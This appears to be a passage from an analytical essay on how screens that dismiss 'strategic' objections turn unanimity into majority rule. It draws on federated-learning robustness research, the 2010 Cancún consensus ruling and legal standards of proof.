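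All this is a good reason to expect some strategic objections, but it's little help in estimating how many there will be. The theorem shows only that in some situations somebody could gain by misreporting their preferences. It also doesn't cover the simplest unanimity votes, which have just two possible outcomes. If the river either moves or stays, and nobody can win a payment, then nobody has a reason to misreport which outcome they prefer. People start to have a reason to bluff when an objection could lead to a third outcome, in which the river moves and the objector gets something extra.

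### Objections that are neither sincere nor strategic

So far the choice has been between people who mean their objections and people who want something in return for dropping them. In another position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the annotators' answers don't express a settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that on some political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related.

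Ghafouri and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. People may have no real opinion and answer only because somebody asked, which researchers call a *non-attitude*. They may form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and form a different one next time. Or the survey may be flawed, for example because people misread the task. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded.

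In one set of ratings, an annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as faults in the measurement and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common genuine preferences are among all annotators. In a second set, annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17 per cent of the time.

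Careless annotators might explain some of the inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they also appear among people who passed attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and subject of the question. Still, rating a chatbot's greeting is very different from objecting to a plan for one's own valley. People who attend a hearing have presumably thought about the plan, and most probably have a settled view.

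Unsettled answers seem more likely if the AI system messages all 1,000 residents and asks each to tap "accept" or "object". Someone might tap "object" on Monday because the message mentioned construction noise, and "accept" on Friday because a reminder mentioned flood protection. This person wasn't seeking a concession, so the objection wasn't strategic. But it isn't clearly sincere either, because whether they would repeat it depends on how the question is framed. A screen that sorts objections only into strategic and sincere may well mistake the change of mind for an abandoned bluff.

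Asking again after a few weeks, or in different words, would help to identify such answers. The river objector should do well on this test, since the belief is firm and doesn't depend on how the question is worded. A competent bluffer should also do well, since they only have to remember what they said. But whoever writes the questions has to know which ones mean the same thing to the person answering. A model that treats moving a river and digging an irrigation ditch from it as almost the same could classify the river objector's answers as inconsistent.

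People can also be consistent and still be misunderstood. Ghafouri and colleagues note that asking annotators the same question repeatedly won't show whether they mean different things by a word such as "helpful". The river objector may say every time that the plan would "harm" the river, meaning it would change the river's course. A model that takes "harm" to mean pollution could check the plan for pollution, find none and judge the objection baseless.

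Discarding unstable answers can also change the result. In the ratings of harmful requests, the more consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Under a unanimity rule, leaving out one unstable objection could be enough to approve moving the river.

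## How dismissals turn unanimity into majority rule

Planners who use a sincerity screen no longer follow a unanimity rule, because they act whenever no objection survives the screen. The *effective rule* is the decision rule they follow in practice. How far it falls short of unanimity depends on how often the screen dismisses sincere objections and on whether it keeps making this mistake with the same people.

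### Strength in numbers

Suppose k people sincerely object to a plan, and the screen wrongly dismisses each objection with probability d. One surviving objection stops the plan, so it goes ahead only if the screen dismisses all k. If the mistakes are independent, this happens with probability d^k. With d = 0.3, the plan goes ahead 30 per cent of the time against one objector but only about 0.24 per cent of the time against five.

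People who share a value can't count on this protection, because a judge who misreads the value will dismiss all their objections. Because the same error affects every objection, the chance of an override stays at 30 per cent however many people object.

Many screens probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the judge misreads the river belief and dismisses everyone who holds it. Otherwise, the judge considers each believer separately, with a 12.5 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing each one. A lone objector still faces a 30 per cent chance of dismissal, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

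| Sincere objectors | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20% | 30% |

When the judge's errors are partly shared across objectors, a second sincere objector adds a little protection against wrongful dismissal, and further ones add hardly any. Five people who object for five unrelated reasons are much safer than five who share one reason, because the judge would have to misread all five reasons to dismiss everyone.

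Small error rates also add up over many decisions. Suppose an AI system plans 20 actions, and one person with a rare value sincerely objects to each. If the errors are independent and d is 0.3, the chance of at least one wrongful override is 1 − 0.7^20, or 99.9 per cent. Even if d were 0.05, the chance would be 64 per cent.

If all 20 objectors hold the river belief and the judge either understands it or doesn't, there is a 70 per cent chance that nobody is overridden and a 30 per cent chance that all 20 are. The average is six overrides, the same as when the judge's errors are independent. But independent errors affect people with different values, while a shared error may take away one group's veto every time.

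A screen's overall accuracy can hide how often it dismisses sincere objectors with rare values. If 95 of 100 sincere objectors have familiar values and five have rare ones, a screen that wrongly dismisses 1 per cent of the familiar objections and 80 per cent of the rare ones makes about five mistakes. Its designer can truthfully report that it judges about 95 per cent of sincere objectors correctly. Yet the veto works 99 times in 100 for objectors with familiar values, such as a farmer with a flooded field, and only one time in five for those with rare values, such as the river objector.

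Planners who know this have less reason to look after people like the river objector. If they have to choose between a road through a farmer's field and one through a place that one resident considers sacred, the farmer can almost certainly stop them and the other resident probably can't. The harm from one project after another can then fall on the people whose objections the screen dismisses, even if nobody intends it.

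### When rarity counts as evidence

A judge who treats an objection's rarity as evidence of bluffing is applying a numerical threshold, perhaps without realising it. Suppose a judge thinks that four in five objectors are sincere and that one bluffer in 50 would use the river as a pretext, and dismisses anyone who is more likely to be bluffing than not. By Bayes' rule, the judge will dismiss the river objector after estimating that fewer than one sincere objector in 200 shares the river objector's belief. If the judge instead thinks that one bluffer in ten would use the river, the threshold rises to one sincere objector in 40.

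Suppose the judge goes only by numbers and dismisses any objection raised by fewer than 50 of the valley's 1,000 residents. If 49 people object to moving the river, all for the same reason, and 951 accept the plan, it goes ahead. The valley now has a supermajority rule that requires about 95 per cent support. If the judge instead dismisses any objection raised by fewer than 500 people, 501 acceptances are enough, and the valley has majority rule.

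The effective rule can be weaker still, because a judge who counts how many people share each objection may never add the objectors together. Suppose 980 residents oppose a plan for 20 different reasons, with 49 people behind each reason. A judge who dismisses any objection shared by fewer than 50 people will dismiss them all, and the plan will go ahead with the support of 20 people, even though ordinary majority rule would have rejected it.

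A judge might try to avoid a fixed number by asking a panel of residents whether they find an objection believable. If the panel decides by majority, an objection counts only if most members can imagine someone meaning it, so majority rule determines whose objections count. In the valley, nearly everyone on the panel would gain from dismissing the river objector.

Even a threshold that dismisses only lone objectors changes the rule greatly, because it turns unanimity into the all-but-one rule from Miettinen and Vanberg's bargaining model.

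### Why a head count can't separate bluffers from believers

One might hope for a rule that stops small groups of bluffers without touching small groups of sincere objectors. No rule based on numbers alone can do this. Suppose a designer wants a rule that no 20 bluffers can block, whoever they are. Now compare two valleys:

- In one valley, 980 people accept the plan and 20 object as a bluff.
- In the other, 980 people accept the plan and 20 sincerely object.

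Both valleys have the same counts, so a rule that uses only the counts must give the same result in each. The designer has required the rule to approve the plan in the valley with the bluffers, so it must also approve the plan in the valley with the sincere objectors. In general, any count-based rule that can override any f strategic objectors must also override any f sincere ones. Making the rule random doesn't help, because the same counts would still produce the same odds of approval.

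The argument applies to counts and to any other evidence that would look the same in both valleys, including a refusal of money or a well-written statement that a bluffer could copy. A judge can avoid this problem only with evidence that bluffers would find hard to produce, such as the ten-year-old letter about the river, and most sincere objectors have no such evidence.

### A matching result about averages

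Computer scientists face a precise version of this problem in *federated learning*, where many parties train a model together without pooling their data. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, a long list of numbers, to a server. The server averages everyone's changes and sends back the updated model.

A single attacker can ruin an ordinary average by sending enormous numbers. Designers therefore use robust averages, such as the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest few values before averaging the rest. To set one up, they usually have to guess how many participants might be attackers, because they don't know the true number. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens when that guess is wrong. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants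 who may send anything at all.)

Suppose there are n participants, f of them are attackers, and the designer guards against f̂. An averaging method counts as robust if its result stays close to the honest participants' average, whichever n − f̂ participants turn out to be the honest ones. "Close" means that the squared error is at most some multiple, κ, of the variance among those participants, so the method has to be more accurate when they agree more. Chen and colleagues proved that if the designer guards against at least as many attackers as there really are, the multiple that applies to the participants who really are honest can't be smaller than

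κ = f̂ ÷ (n − f − f̂)

With 100 participants, 20 suspected attackers and no real ones, this comes to 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. The proof uses a simple case in which everyone is honest, 80 participants send 0 and 20 send 1. The designer can't rule out that those 20 are attackers. The 80 who sent 0 agree perfectly, so their variance is zero. The guarantee therefore allows no error, and the result must be exactly 0. The true average is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. The variance among all 100 is 0.16, and the ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25.

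The 20 honest dissenters have no effect on the result. The method has to work even if they are attackers, so it ignores them without first establishing that they are dishonest.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, protecting a model against attackers reduced its accuracy mainly when honest participants had different data. Sixteen participants trained the model to sort photographs into ten categories. When their data differed greatly and nobody attacked, the model sorted about 66 per cent of photographs correctly without protection. Guarding against four attackers cut this to 48 per cent, and guarding against seven cut it to 43 per cent. When the participants had similar data, guarding against seven lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

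The protection was also necessary, because when four participants actually attacked, the unprotected model got about 10 per cent right, no better than guessing. Guarding against four attackers raised this to 55 per cent with very different data and 76 per cent with similar data.

In the example with 100 participants, ignoring 20 of them moves the average from 0.2 to 0, whereas ignoring one person's veto can turn a blocked plan into an approved one. Guarding against a single attacker barely affects an average of 100 numbers (the formula gives 1 ÷ 99), but guarding a unanimity rule against a single bluffer takes the veto away from every lone objector.

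Chen and colleagues advise designers never to underestimate the number of attackers, because a single attacker they didn't allow for can make an average arbitrarily bad. That advice doesn't carry over to the valley, because a bluffer the judge misses can keep the river where it is or extract a payment but can't move it somewhere worse.

### Which hospitals lose influence

The proof shows that honest dissenters can lose their influence, but not which ones will in practice. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, November 2026) examined this using real medical data: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and skin lesion images from six centres. It tested eight ways of combining their contributions, with and without simulated attacks.

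When every hospital was honest, most of the robust methods that gave hospitals equal weight reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual changes. In the heart data, this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 patients in the training set, and its influence fell to between 49 and 66 per cent of an equal share. In the skin data, it was the largest centre. Taking the median reduced that centre's influence to 48 per cent of an equal share and raised the smallest centre's to about one and a half times an equal share.

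This suggests that such methods penalise being unusual, which often but not always goes with being small. A hospital can be unusual because it sees different patients, just as a resident can be unusual because they hold a different belief about rivers. The comparison is limited because hospitals contribute data rather than values, and a hospital with less influence may still do well. In the heart data, taking the median raised accuracy for the worst-served hospital from 66.6 to 69.8 per cent, even though the Swiss hospital had lost half its influence.

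Malkani also tested versions that gave larger hospitals more weight, and one of them amounted almost literally to majority rule. It used a median weighted by the number of training images, which always follows whoever holds more than half the weight. The largest skin centre had 53.4 per cent of the images, so it alone determined the result. For one of the other five centres, accuracy on its own patients fell from 74.3 per cent under a weighted average to 43.1 per cent. The five would have lost almost nothing by leaving the project. A unanimity rule that weights consent by each person's stake, and then ignores small objections, could give one large landowner the same power in the valley.

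The methods were also weak against attackers who looked ordinary. In one simulated attack, a dishonest hospital kept its changes within the normal range of the honest ones. In the heart data, this hardly affected the worst-served honest hospital under a plain average, but lowered its result by 9.5 percentage points under the median. Similarly, a screen for unusual objections will miss the bluffer who claims to love a childhood home.

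One method, centred clipping, came close to avoiding the problem. It limits how far any single contribution can pull the result without discarding it. With no attackers, it stayed within 0.2 points of a plain average in two of the datasets and beat it by 2.5 points in the heart data. The method has no obvious counterpart in a yes-or-no decision, where an objection either stops the plan or doesn't.

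The study covers only three datasets, uses simple models and, for heart disease, compares just four hospitals. Its finding about unusual contributions is still plausible, because robust averages discount values far from the rest.

### Bolivia at Cancún

A unanimity rule can also weaken without a screen if the chair decides that one objection isn't enough to block a decision. This happened at the United Nations climate conference in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2010.

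By the 2010 Cancún conference, the 194 parties to the UN climate convention had been meeting for 15 years without agreeing on a voting rule. They took decisions by "consensus", which they hadn't defined. On the opening day, Papua New Guinea proposed voting as a last resort, according to *Cancún Climate Change Conference* (2010), a report by IISD, a research institute that covers the talks. Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the consensus rule, and the parties didn't agree to change it.

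On the last evening, the Mexican presidency offered the delegates two texts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Meena Raman of the Third World Network, an organisation that follows the talks for developing countries, gives a detailed account of what followed. Raman, in *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections*, reports that delegates had about three hours to read them. Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, then explained why his country rejected both:

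- The texts aimed to limit warming to 2°C. Solón said this gave only a 50 per cent chance of stabilising the climate, and that nobody would put their child on a plane with a 50 per cent chance of crashing.
- They referred to a list of rich countries' pledges to cut emissions, in a document that did not yet exist. Solón called this a blank cheque. If the list repeated the pledges from the previous year's conference in Copenhagen, he said, it would lead to about 4°C of warming.
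- They did not guarantee a second round of binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the existing treaty on emissions.
- They promised $100 billion a year without saying whether it would come from rich countries or from carbon markets, and invited the World Bank, which Bolivia thought donors controlled, to look after a new climate fund.
- They left out patents on clean technology, although Bolivia had offered to settle for a workshop on the subject.

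At least one of these complaints was plainly correct. In a footnote to *The Cancun Climate Agreements* (2011), the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani remarks that it is unusual for a decision to take note of documents that don't exist. Other countries shared some of Bolivia's concerns. Cuba was dissatisfied with the text and Ecuador called for improvements, while Norway said afterwards that many people in the room shared the concerns but could deal with them in later years. Raman writes that many developing countries accepted the texts despite their doubts because they feared a second collapse after Copenhagen. Their acceptance is therefore better evidence of their view of having no deal than of their view of this one.

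### The ruling on consensus

Solón argued that there was no consensus, because consensus means that no country explicitly objects. The conference president, the Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, disagreed. According to IISD, she said that everyone has a right to a hearing and to due consideration, and that Bolivia had received both, but that "consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto". She said that she couldn't disregard the other 193 parties. She then recorded Bolivia's position and declared the decisions adopted, and most of the room cheered.

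The American envoy, Todd Stern, defended the ruling, saying that the parties had never adopted their rules of procedure and that their practice had been closer to general agreement than to consensus. The economist Gernot Wagner made a practical argument for it in an Environmental Defense Fund blog post, *The rule of consensus doesn't mean unanimity*, writing that unanimous consent among some 190 countries is almost always out of reach. Many of the countries most vulnerable to climate change also spoke in favour of the compromise.

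Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, agreed that the conference had stretched the word "consensus" further than ever before in the UN climate talks, and that its decisions rested on rules nobody had adopted. But he argued that the UN process most needed substantive decisions to keep its legitimacy, and he thought an agreement reached outside the UN would probably have been weaker. This is a reasonable defence of the outcome, but it would justify overriding almost any lone objector when the deal is important enough.

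Bolivia seems to have had the better case about what "consensus" means. Rajamani's article cites several treaties and rulebooks, including the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the World Trade Organization's dispute rules, that treat consensus as the absence of a formal objection. She also points out that the draft rules let a president announce decisions but not take or interpret them. The precedents for "consensus minus one" excluded countries that had broken their obligations, and nobody had found that Bolivia had done so. A year earlier in Copenhagen, objections from a few countries had stopped the conference from adopting its main agreement.

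The ruling also left the effective rule unclear. It established that 193 countries could override one, but not whether 190 could override four. A policy brief from Better Climate Governance (2021) warned that decisions become unpredictable if consensus only sometimes requires that nobody objects. It added that ignoring a party shows a lack of respect and may lead to obstruction later. The written rule had not changed, and on the night of the ruling a vice-president of the conference reported that talks about changing it had failed.

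An overruled country keeps some protection that the river objector would lack. Decisions by these conferences are generally not legally binding, so Bolivia could still refuse to act on the agreement, but nobody in the valley can opt out once the planners have moved the river.

### Did anyone call the objection tactical?

Espinosa overruled Bolivia on the meaning of consensus, without saying that it was bluffing. Her reasons would have applied equally to a sincere objection and a strategic one, so Cancún is not an example of a sincerity screen. It shows the related danger that a chair who goes by how many parties agree can overrule an objection without considering the motives behind it.

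Some people other than the chair did question Bolivia's conduct. Solón wrote in *Why Bolivia Stood Alone in Opposing the Cancun Climate Agreement* that others had accused his country of being "obstructionist, obstinate and unrealistic". The closest thing to a charge that Bolivia's objection was tactical was an opinion piece in Grist (2010), an American environmental magazine, published on 10 December, the day of the final negotiations. It accused Bolivia of "abuse of the consensus process" and compared it to Saudi Arabia in the 1990s, which the piece said had used any tactics it could to disrupt progress. Green Left's *Bolivia right to reject Cancun climate farce* identifies the author as Glenn Hurowitz of the Center for International Policy.

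Even this was mainly a complaint about obstruction, and someone can obstruct a deal because they sincerely think it is terrible. The piece suggested that concessions on indigenous people's control of forest funding might win Bolivia over, but, as with the farmer, accepting them wouldn't have made the objection strategic. "Unrealistic" is a criticism of what Bolivia wanted, not evidence that Bolivia didn't really want it.

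Bolivia's earlier record also suggests that its objection was sincere. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of Bolivia on Climate Change Talks* (2010) shows that Solón had publicly objected six months earlier that a negotiating text ignored his country's submissions. He wrote in *Third World Resurgence* that Bolivia's proposals came from a conference of 35,000 people in Cochabamba, Bolivia, in April 2010. This is only moderate evidence, because the negotiations had already begun and a country that planned to bargain hard might also have objected early. Still, Bolivia refused every version of the deal until the end, alone and with no offer under discussion, which would have been an odd way to seek a concession.

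Bolivia told the conference that it was asking for a proper discussion of its proposals, not claiming a veto. Someone who suspected a bluff might have heard this as an opening for a bargain. A delegation that had received a long text a few hours earlier and wanted to change it could equally have said the same thing.

### Later climate conferences

Later presidents have not always followed Espinosa's example. At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, Colombia formally objected after the president, André Corrêa do Lago, declared one of the less prominent texts adopted. The Straits Times' *Boos, blow-ups and last-minute pause as a chaotic COP30 closes out* reports that he suspended the session for more than an hour while diplomats conferred, and apologised for having missed Colombia's earlier attempt to speak.

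In November 2026, the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others stopped the main political agreement at COP31, the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, by rejecting a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels. Hindustan Times' *No deal* quotes the conference president, Murat Kurum, telling the hall, "We recognise that there is no consensus on this document." It was the first time since Copenhagen that a conference had failed to adopt its main text. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) notes that the rejected agreement has no standing, although the parties adopted separate decisions on other subjects.

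Hürriyet Daily News' *Kurum rules out new draft after COP31 deadlock* reports that Kurum accused some countries of blocking progress by focusing on individual words and raising matters unrelated to climate change. He still treated their objections as decisive, so a chair can evidently doubt that an objector is being reasonable and count the objection anyway.

Antalya is closer to Copenhagen, where several countries objected, than to Cancún, so it doesn't show that a lone country would now succeed where Bolivia failed. The objectors included the whole European Union, and more than 130 countries had wanted the text to repeat an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia had resisted stronger wording, and the prospect of their objections had probably shaped the draft that the European Union and others rejected.

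The deadlock revived the argument over whether to replace the rule openly. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* reports that Panama had asked for a way to move to simple-majority voting, much as Papua New Guinea had asked in 2010 for votes as a last resort. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, defended consensus by pointing to the 2015 Paris Agreement, but wanted outside advice on possible reforms. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who helped lead the talks, pointed out that ending the consensus rule would itself require consensus.

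## How sure a judge should be before dismissing an objection

A judge can seldom be certain whether an objector is sincere, so a sincerity screen needs a threshold, a probability of sincerity below which the judge dismisses the objection. The right threshold depends on the harm of dismissing a sincere objection compared with the harm of accepting a strategic one.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a false acceptance costs A, a false dismissal costs D, and the judge puts the probability that the objector is sincere at p. Dismissing the objection is a mistake if the objector is sincere, so its expected cost is p × D. Accepting it is a mistake if the objector is bluffing, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. The judge should therefore dismiss only if p × D is less than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as

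p < A ÷ (A + D)

If dismissing a sincere objection is as bad as heeding a bluff, a judge should dismiss an objection only when the chance that it is sincere is below 50 per cent. If dismissing a sincere objection is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, so the judge must be more than 90 per cent sure that an objection is a bluff before dismissing it.

Legal scholars have used this reasoning since the late 1960s to ask how sure a court should be of someone's guilt before convicting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, a court that considers convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, writes the threshold as s ÷ (s + 1), where s is how many times worse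 a false conviction is than a false acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means s is 10, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

In the valley, a judge who thinks that one in 500 sincere objectors would raise the river objection puts the chance of sincerity at 29 per cent. That judge would dismiss the objection if a false dismissal and a false acceptance were equally bad, but not if a false dismissal were nine times as bad. A judge who thinks the figure is one in 5,000 puts the chance at 4 per cent and would dismiss the objection in both cases. That judge would accept it only if a false dismissal were at least 25 times as bad as a false acceptance, or 250 times as bad if the estimate were one in 50,000.

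If a judge underestimates how many people hold a belief by a factor of ten, the error cancels out a tenfold increase in caution. A cautious threshold protects objectors when the judge is unsure whether they are sincere. It doesn't protect someone who objects because of a value the judge barely recognises, because the judge then has very little doubt that the objection is strategic.

Hilary Evans Cameron, a legal scholar who spent a decade representing refugee claimants in Canada, has studied judges of this kind. Asylum seekers often have no documents, so the result depends on whether an official believes them. In *Toward 'fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments*, Evans Cameron (2019) argued that officials should give claimants the benefit of the doubt. Some feared that this would let everybody in, but she replied that officials would still feel sure enough to reject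 many claims. Hundreds of studies have found that people who try to tell whether a stranger is lying by watching for signs do only slightly better than chance. Experience makes them more confident but no more accurate. Her reply is reassuring about bluffers, but the river objector is still at risk, because a confident judge can dismiss a sincere person under almost any threshold.

A threshold doesn't fix the ratio of mistakes either, so a 10 per cent line need not produce one false dismissal for every nine false acceptances. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) explains that in criminal trials the ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries distinguish them from the innocent. In the earlier example of 20 river objectors, a judge who gave each a 4 per cent chance of being sincere would expect to dismiss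 fewer than one sincere person, but would actually dismiss 16.

### Should the judge's suspicion count?

If the threshold can't protect the river objector, a designer could instead restrict what the judge may hold against an objector. Evans Cameron points out that people accept very unlikely statements all the time. The chance that a stranger's birthday is 5 September is about one in 365, yet hardly anyone doubts a stranger who says so, because the stranger has no reason to lie. Refugee claimants do have a reason to lie, and their stories tend to be improbable because officials meet only the people who got out. An official may doubt that a passport clerk would help someone escape, but the many people whom no clerk helped never reach the hearing.

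She concludes that officials should presume a claimant is telling the truth and reject the evidence only if something convinces them otherwise. In the valley, a similar presumption could stop the judge from counting a belief's strangeness as evidence of bluffing. The river objector would then start at 80 per cent, like everyone else.

The economist and lawyer Kaplow would probably disagree with this. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), he argues that officials deciding what to permit in future would do harm if they ignored how common the good and bad cases are, as would a doctor interpreting a test. This is persuasive where somebody has counted the cases. A doctor knows roughly how many patients have a disease because other tests eventually reveal it. But the judge's figure of one in 5,000 is a guess about people they have never met, so a presumption that overrides it discards very little information.

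Even an accurate figure for how often such objectors bluff might not be enough to justify dismissing one of them. In a case discussed by philosophers, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and nobody knows which. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, but most people think it would be wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against one of them on that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to explain this reaction, along with the reply that it is merely a bias, because all evidence works by comparing a person with others. Dismissing the river objector because most people who talk like that are bluffing would be similar, since the judge would have evidence about the group but none about this person.

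### What sets the two costs

Criminal trials differ importantly from the valley because they deal with things people have already done. Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct separately, such as whether to license a driver, approve a drug or allow a building. The threshold for such decisions should depend on how many harmful and harmless proposals there are, how well the evidence separates them, and how much harm or good each would do. An examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence. A 50 per cent threshold is right only if both kinds of mistake would do equal harm.

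High stakes alone don't change the threshold. If the river mattered ten times as much to everybody, A and D would both be ten times as large, and A ÷ (A + D) would stay the same. Planners who want to dismiss an objector "because this project is so important" have considered only one of these two quantities.

Courts already make such comparisons when deciding whether to order someone to stop doing something. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, proposed a formula for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that last until trial. A court should grant one if the harm from wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the probability that refusing is wrong, exceeds the harm from wrongly granting it, multiplied by the probability that granting is wrong. For permanent injunctions, Kaplow cites a Supreme Court test whose factors include whether the injury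 is irreparable and whether money could make up for it.

D depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, notes that officials usually review preventive detention at regular intervals, which limits the harm of detaining the wrong person. The planners could likewise try the new course for a year and keep the old riverbed intact. This would help a farmer whose field turned out to flood, but it might do nothing for the river objector, who may think the harm is done once the river leaves its course, even if it later returns.

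How sure a judge should be before dismissing an objection depends on how much harm a delay would do and who would suffer it. If the planners can come back next spring with another route, a successful bluffer has delayed the valley's project by one season. If 40 homes flood in the meantime, the delay harms the people living in them but hardly affects their neighbours on the hillside.

Compensation lowers D for people who can accept it. A fair payment might make up for most of what the farmer loses through a false dismissal, but the river objector may find it insulting. Compensation also affects A. If a bluffer accepts a payment and drops the objection, the river still moves and the money only changes hands, which is unfair but not a loss to the valley as a whole. A false acceptance does far more harm if the bluffer asks for too much and the plan collapses.

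Leniency may also attract bluffers. In the earlier example, 16 sincere people and 4 bluffers object about the river. If dismissing a sincere objector is as bad as accepting a bluffer, a judge who knew these numbers should keep accepting the objection until there were more than 16 bluffers. If it is nine times as bad, the judge should accept the objection until there were more than 144. So a designer who thinks false dismissals are much worse can tolerate a large rise in bluffing before becoming stricter, though every extra bluffer adds to the total harm.

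Evans Cameron considers it unfair to make one claimant bear this risk. She imagines a judge who convicts a defendant despite plenty of doubt about their guilt, to discourage other criminals. She argues that the judge's only job is to decide the case, and that reducing crime is the government's job. By the same reasoning, a designer may consider the effect on future bluffers when setting the threshold, but a judge shouldn't dismiss a particular objector to deter others.

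### The harm that caution does

Evans Cameron has a strong argument from refugee law that wrongly rejecting a claim is worse than wrongly accepting one. Anyone who meets the definition of a refugee is a refugee even if officials decide otherwise, whereas an innocent person convicted by a court is guilty in law until another court overturns the verdict. A state that wrongly sends a refugee home has therefore broken its promise under the Refugee Convention. No state can promise never to make mistakes, but it can arrange its procedures so that doubt favours the claimant.

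A group that uses a unanimity rule with a screen makes a similar promise to act only if nobody sincerely objects. Every false dismissal breaks that promise, even if the objector is officially recorded as bluffing. The analogy supports setting D above A but doesn't show by how much, because a refugee sent home may be tortured or killed, and few people in the valley would lose that much.

Blocking good plans also harms people. If the new course would keep floods away from 40 homes, a judge who lets a bluffer stop it leaves those families in danger. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) similarly argues that an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted should be weighed against the risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted. Kaplow suggests that people overlook these victims because the defendant is in the courtroom and they are not. Likewise,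 the objector is present at a hearing in the valley, but nobody yet knows whose home the next flood will destroy.

This is a good reason not to set A close to zero, but a weaker argument for screening than it seems, because a sincere objection leaves the same homes unprotected. If each blocked plan has one objector and four in five objectors are sincere, even a perfect screen would free only one blocked plan in five. Someone who finds the harm from blocked plans intolerable therefore has a complaint about the veto itself and should argue openly for a weaker rule.

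A designer can also abolish the veto without noticing, through the way they add up harms. Kaplow measures harms and benefits by the wellbeing of everyone affected. Suppose each of the 999 neighbours would gain 1 unit of wellbeing from the new course and the objector, if sincere, would lose 300. Moving the river would then produce a net gain of 699 units even if the objector is sincere, so a "false" dismissal does no net harm and the calculation always favours dismissal. Accepting that result means giving up the unanimity rule, so a designer who wants to keep the rule must include in D the wrong of imposing such a loss on someone without their consent. Market prices and surveys can't measure the size of that wrong.

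People disagree widely about how to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Jellema reports an experiment in which former psychiatric patients and doctors compared restraining a patient unnecessarily with failing to restrain one who needed it. The median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain, while the median doctor thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. A judge who applied the patients' ratio to objections would dismiss one only if the chance that it was sincere was below 0.7 per cent, so even an objector with a 4 per cent chance of being sincere would be protected. With the doctors' ratio, the threshold would be 87.5 per cent, and the judge would dismiss an objector who seemed 80 per cent likely to be sincere.

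So it matters a great deal who chooses the ratio. If the 999 neighbours choose it, they will probably think more about delayed projects than about losing a veto they don't expect to need. If each judge chose it, the choices would be inconsistent. In a study cited by Jellema, judges asked how likely harm must be before a short involuntary stay in hospital gave answers from 1 to 56 per cent. The threshold should arguably vary with the harm at stake, but a designer could arrange that by publishing one threshold for reversible plans and a lower one for irreversible plans.

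### What an average hides

A screen for strategic objections can have a low overall error rate and still wrongly dismiss many people with rare values. Suppose 800 people object sincerely. The screen dismisses 15 of the 750 whose values are familiar (2 per cent) and 25 of the 50 whose values are rare (50 per cent). It makes 40 errors in 800 cases, an overall error rate of 5 per cent, but 25 of those errors affect people with rare values.

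The overall error rate can fall while the screen gets worse at handling rare objections. If a retrained screen never dismisses a familiar objection but dismisses 35 of the 50 rare ones, the overall rate falls from 5 per cent to about 4.4 per cent, and a designer who tracks only that rate would count the change as progress.

### Three standards of acceptable error

Comparing standards also requires counting the bluffers, so suppose there are 200 of them alongside the 800 sincere objectors. Suppose also that 160 bluffers claim a familiar value and screening identifies 140 of them, while 40 claim a rare value and screening identifies 30. These detection rates are generous, given how badly people and software detect lies. The designer could screen everyone, only people who cite familiar values, or nobody. The table gives the total loss under each policy in units of A.

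| Policy | False dismissals | False acceptances | Total cost if D = A | Total cost if D = 9A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone | 40 | 30 | 70 | 390 |
| Screen familiar values only | 15 | 60 | 75 | 195 |
| Screen nobody | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

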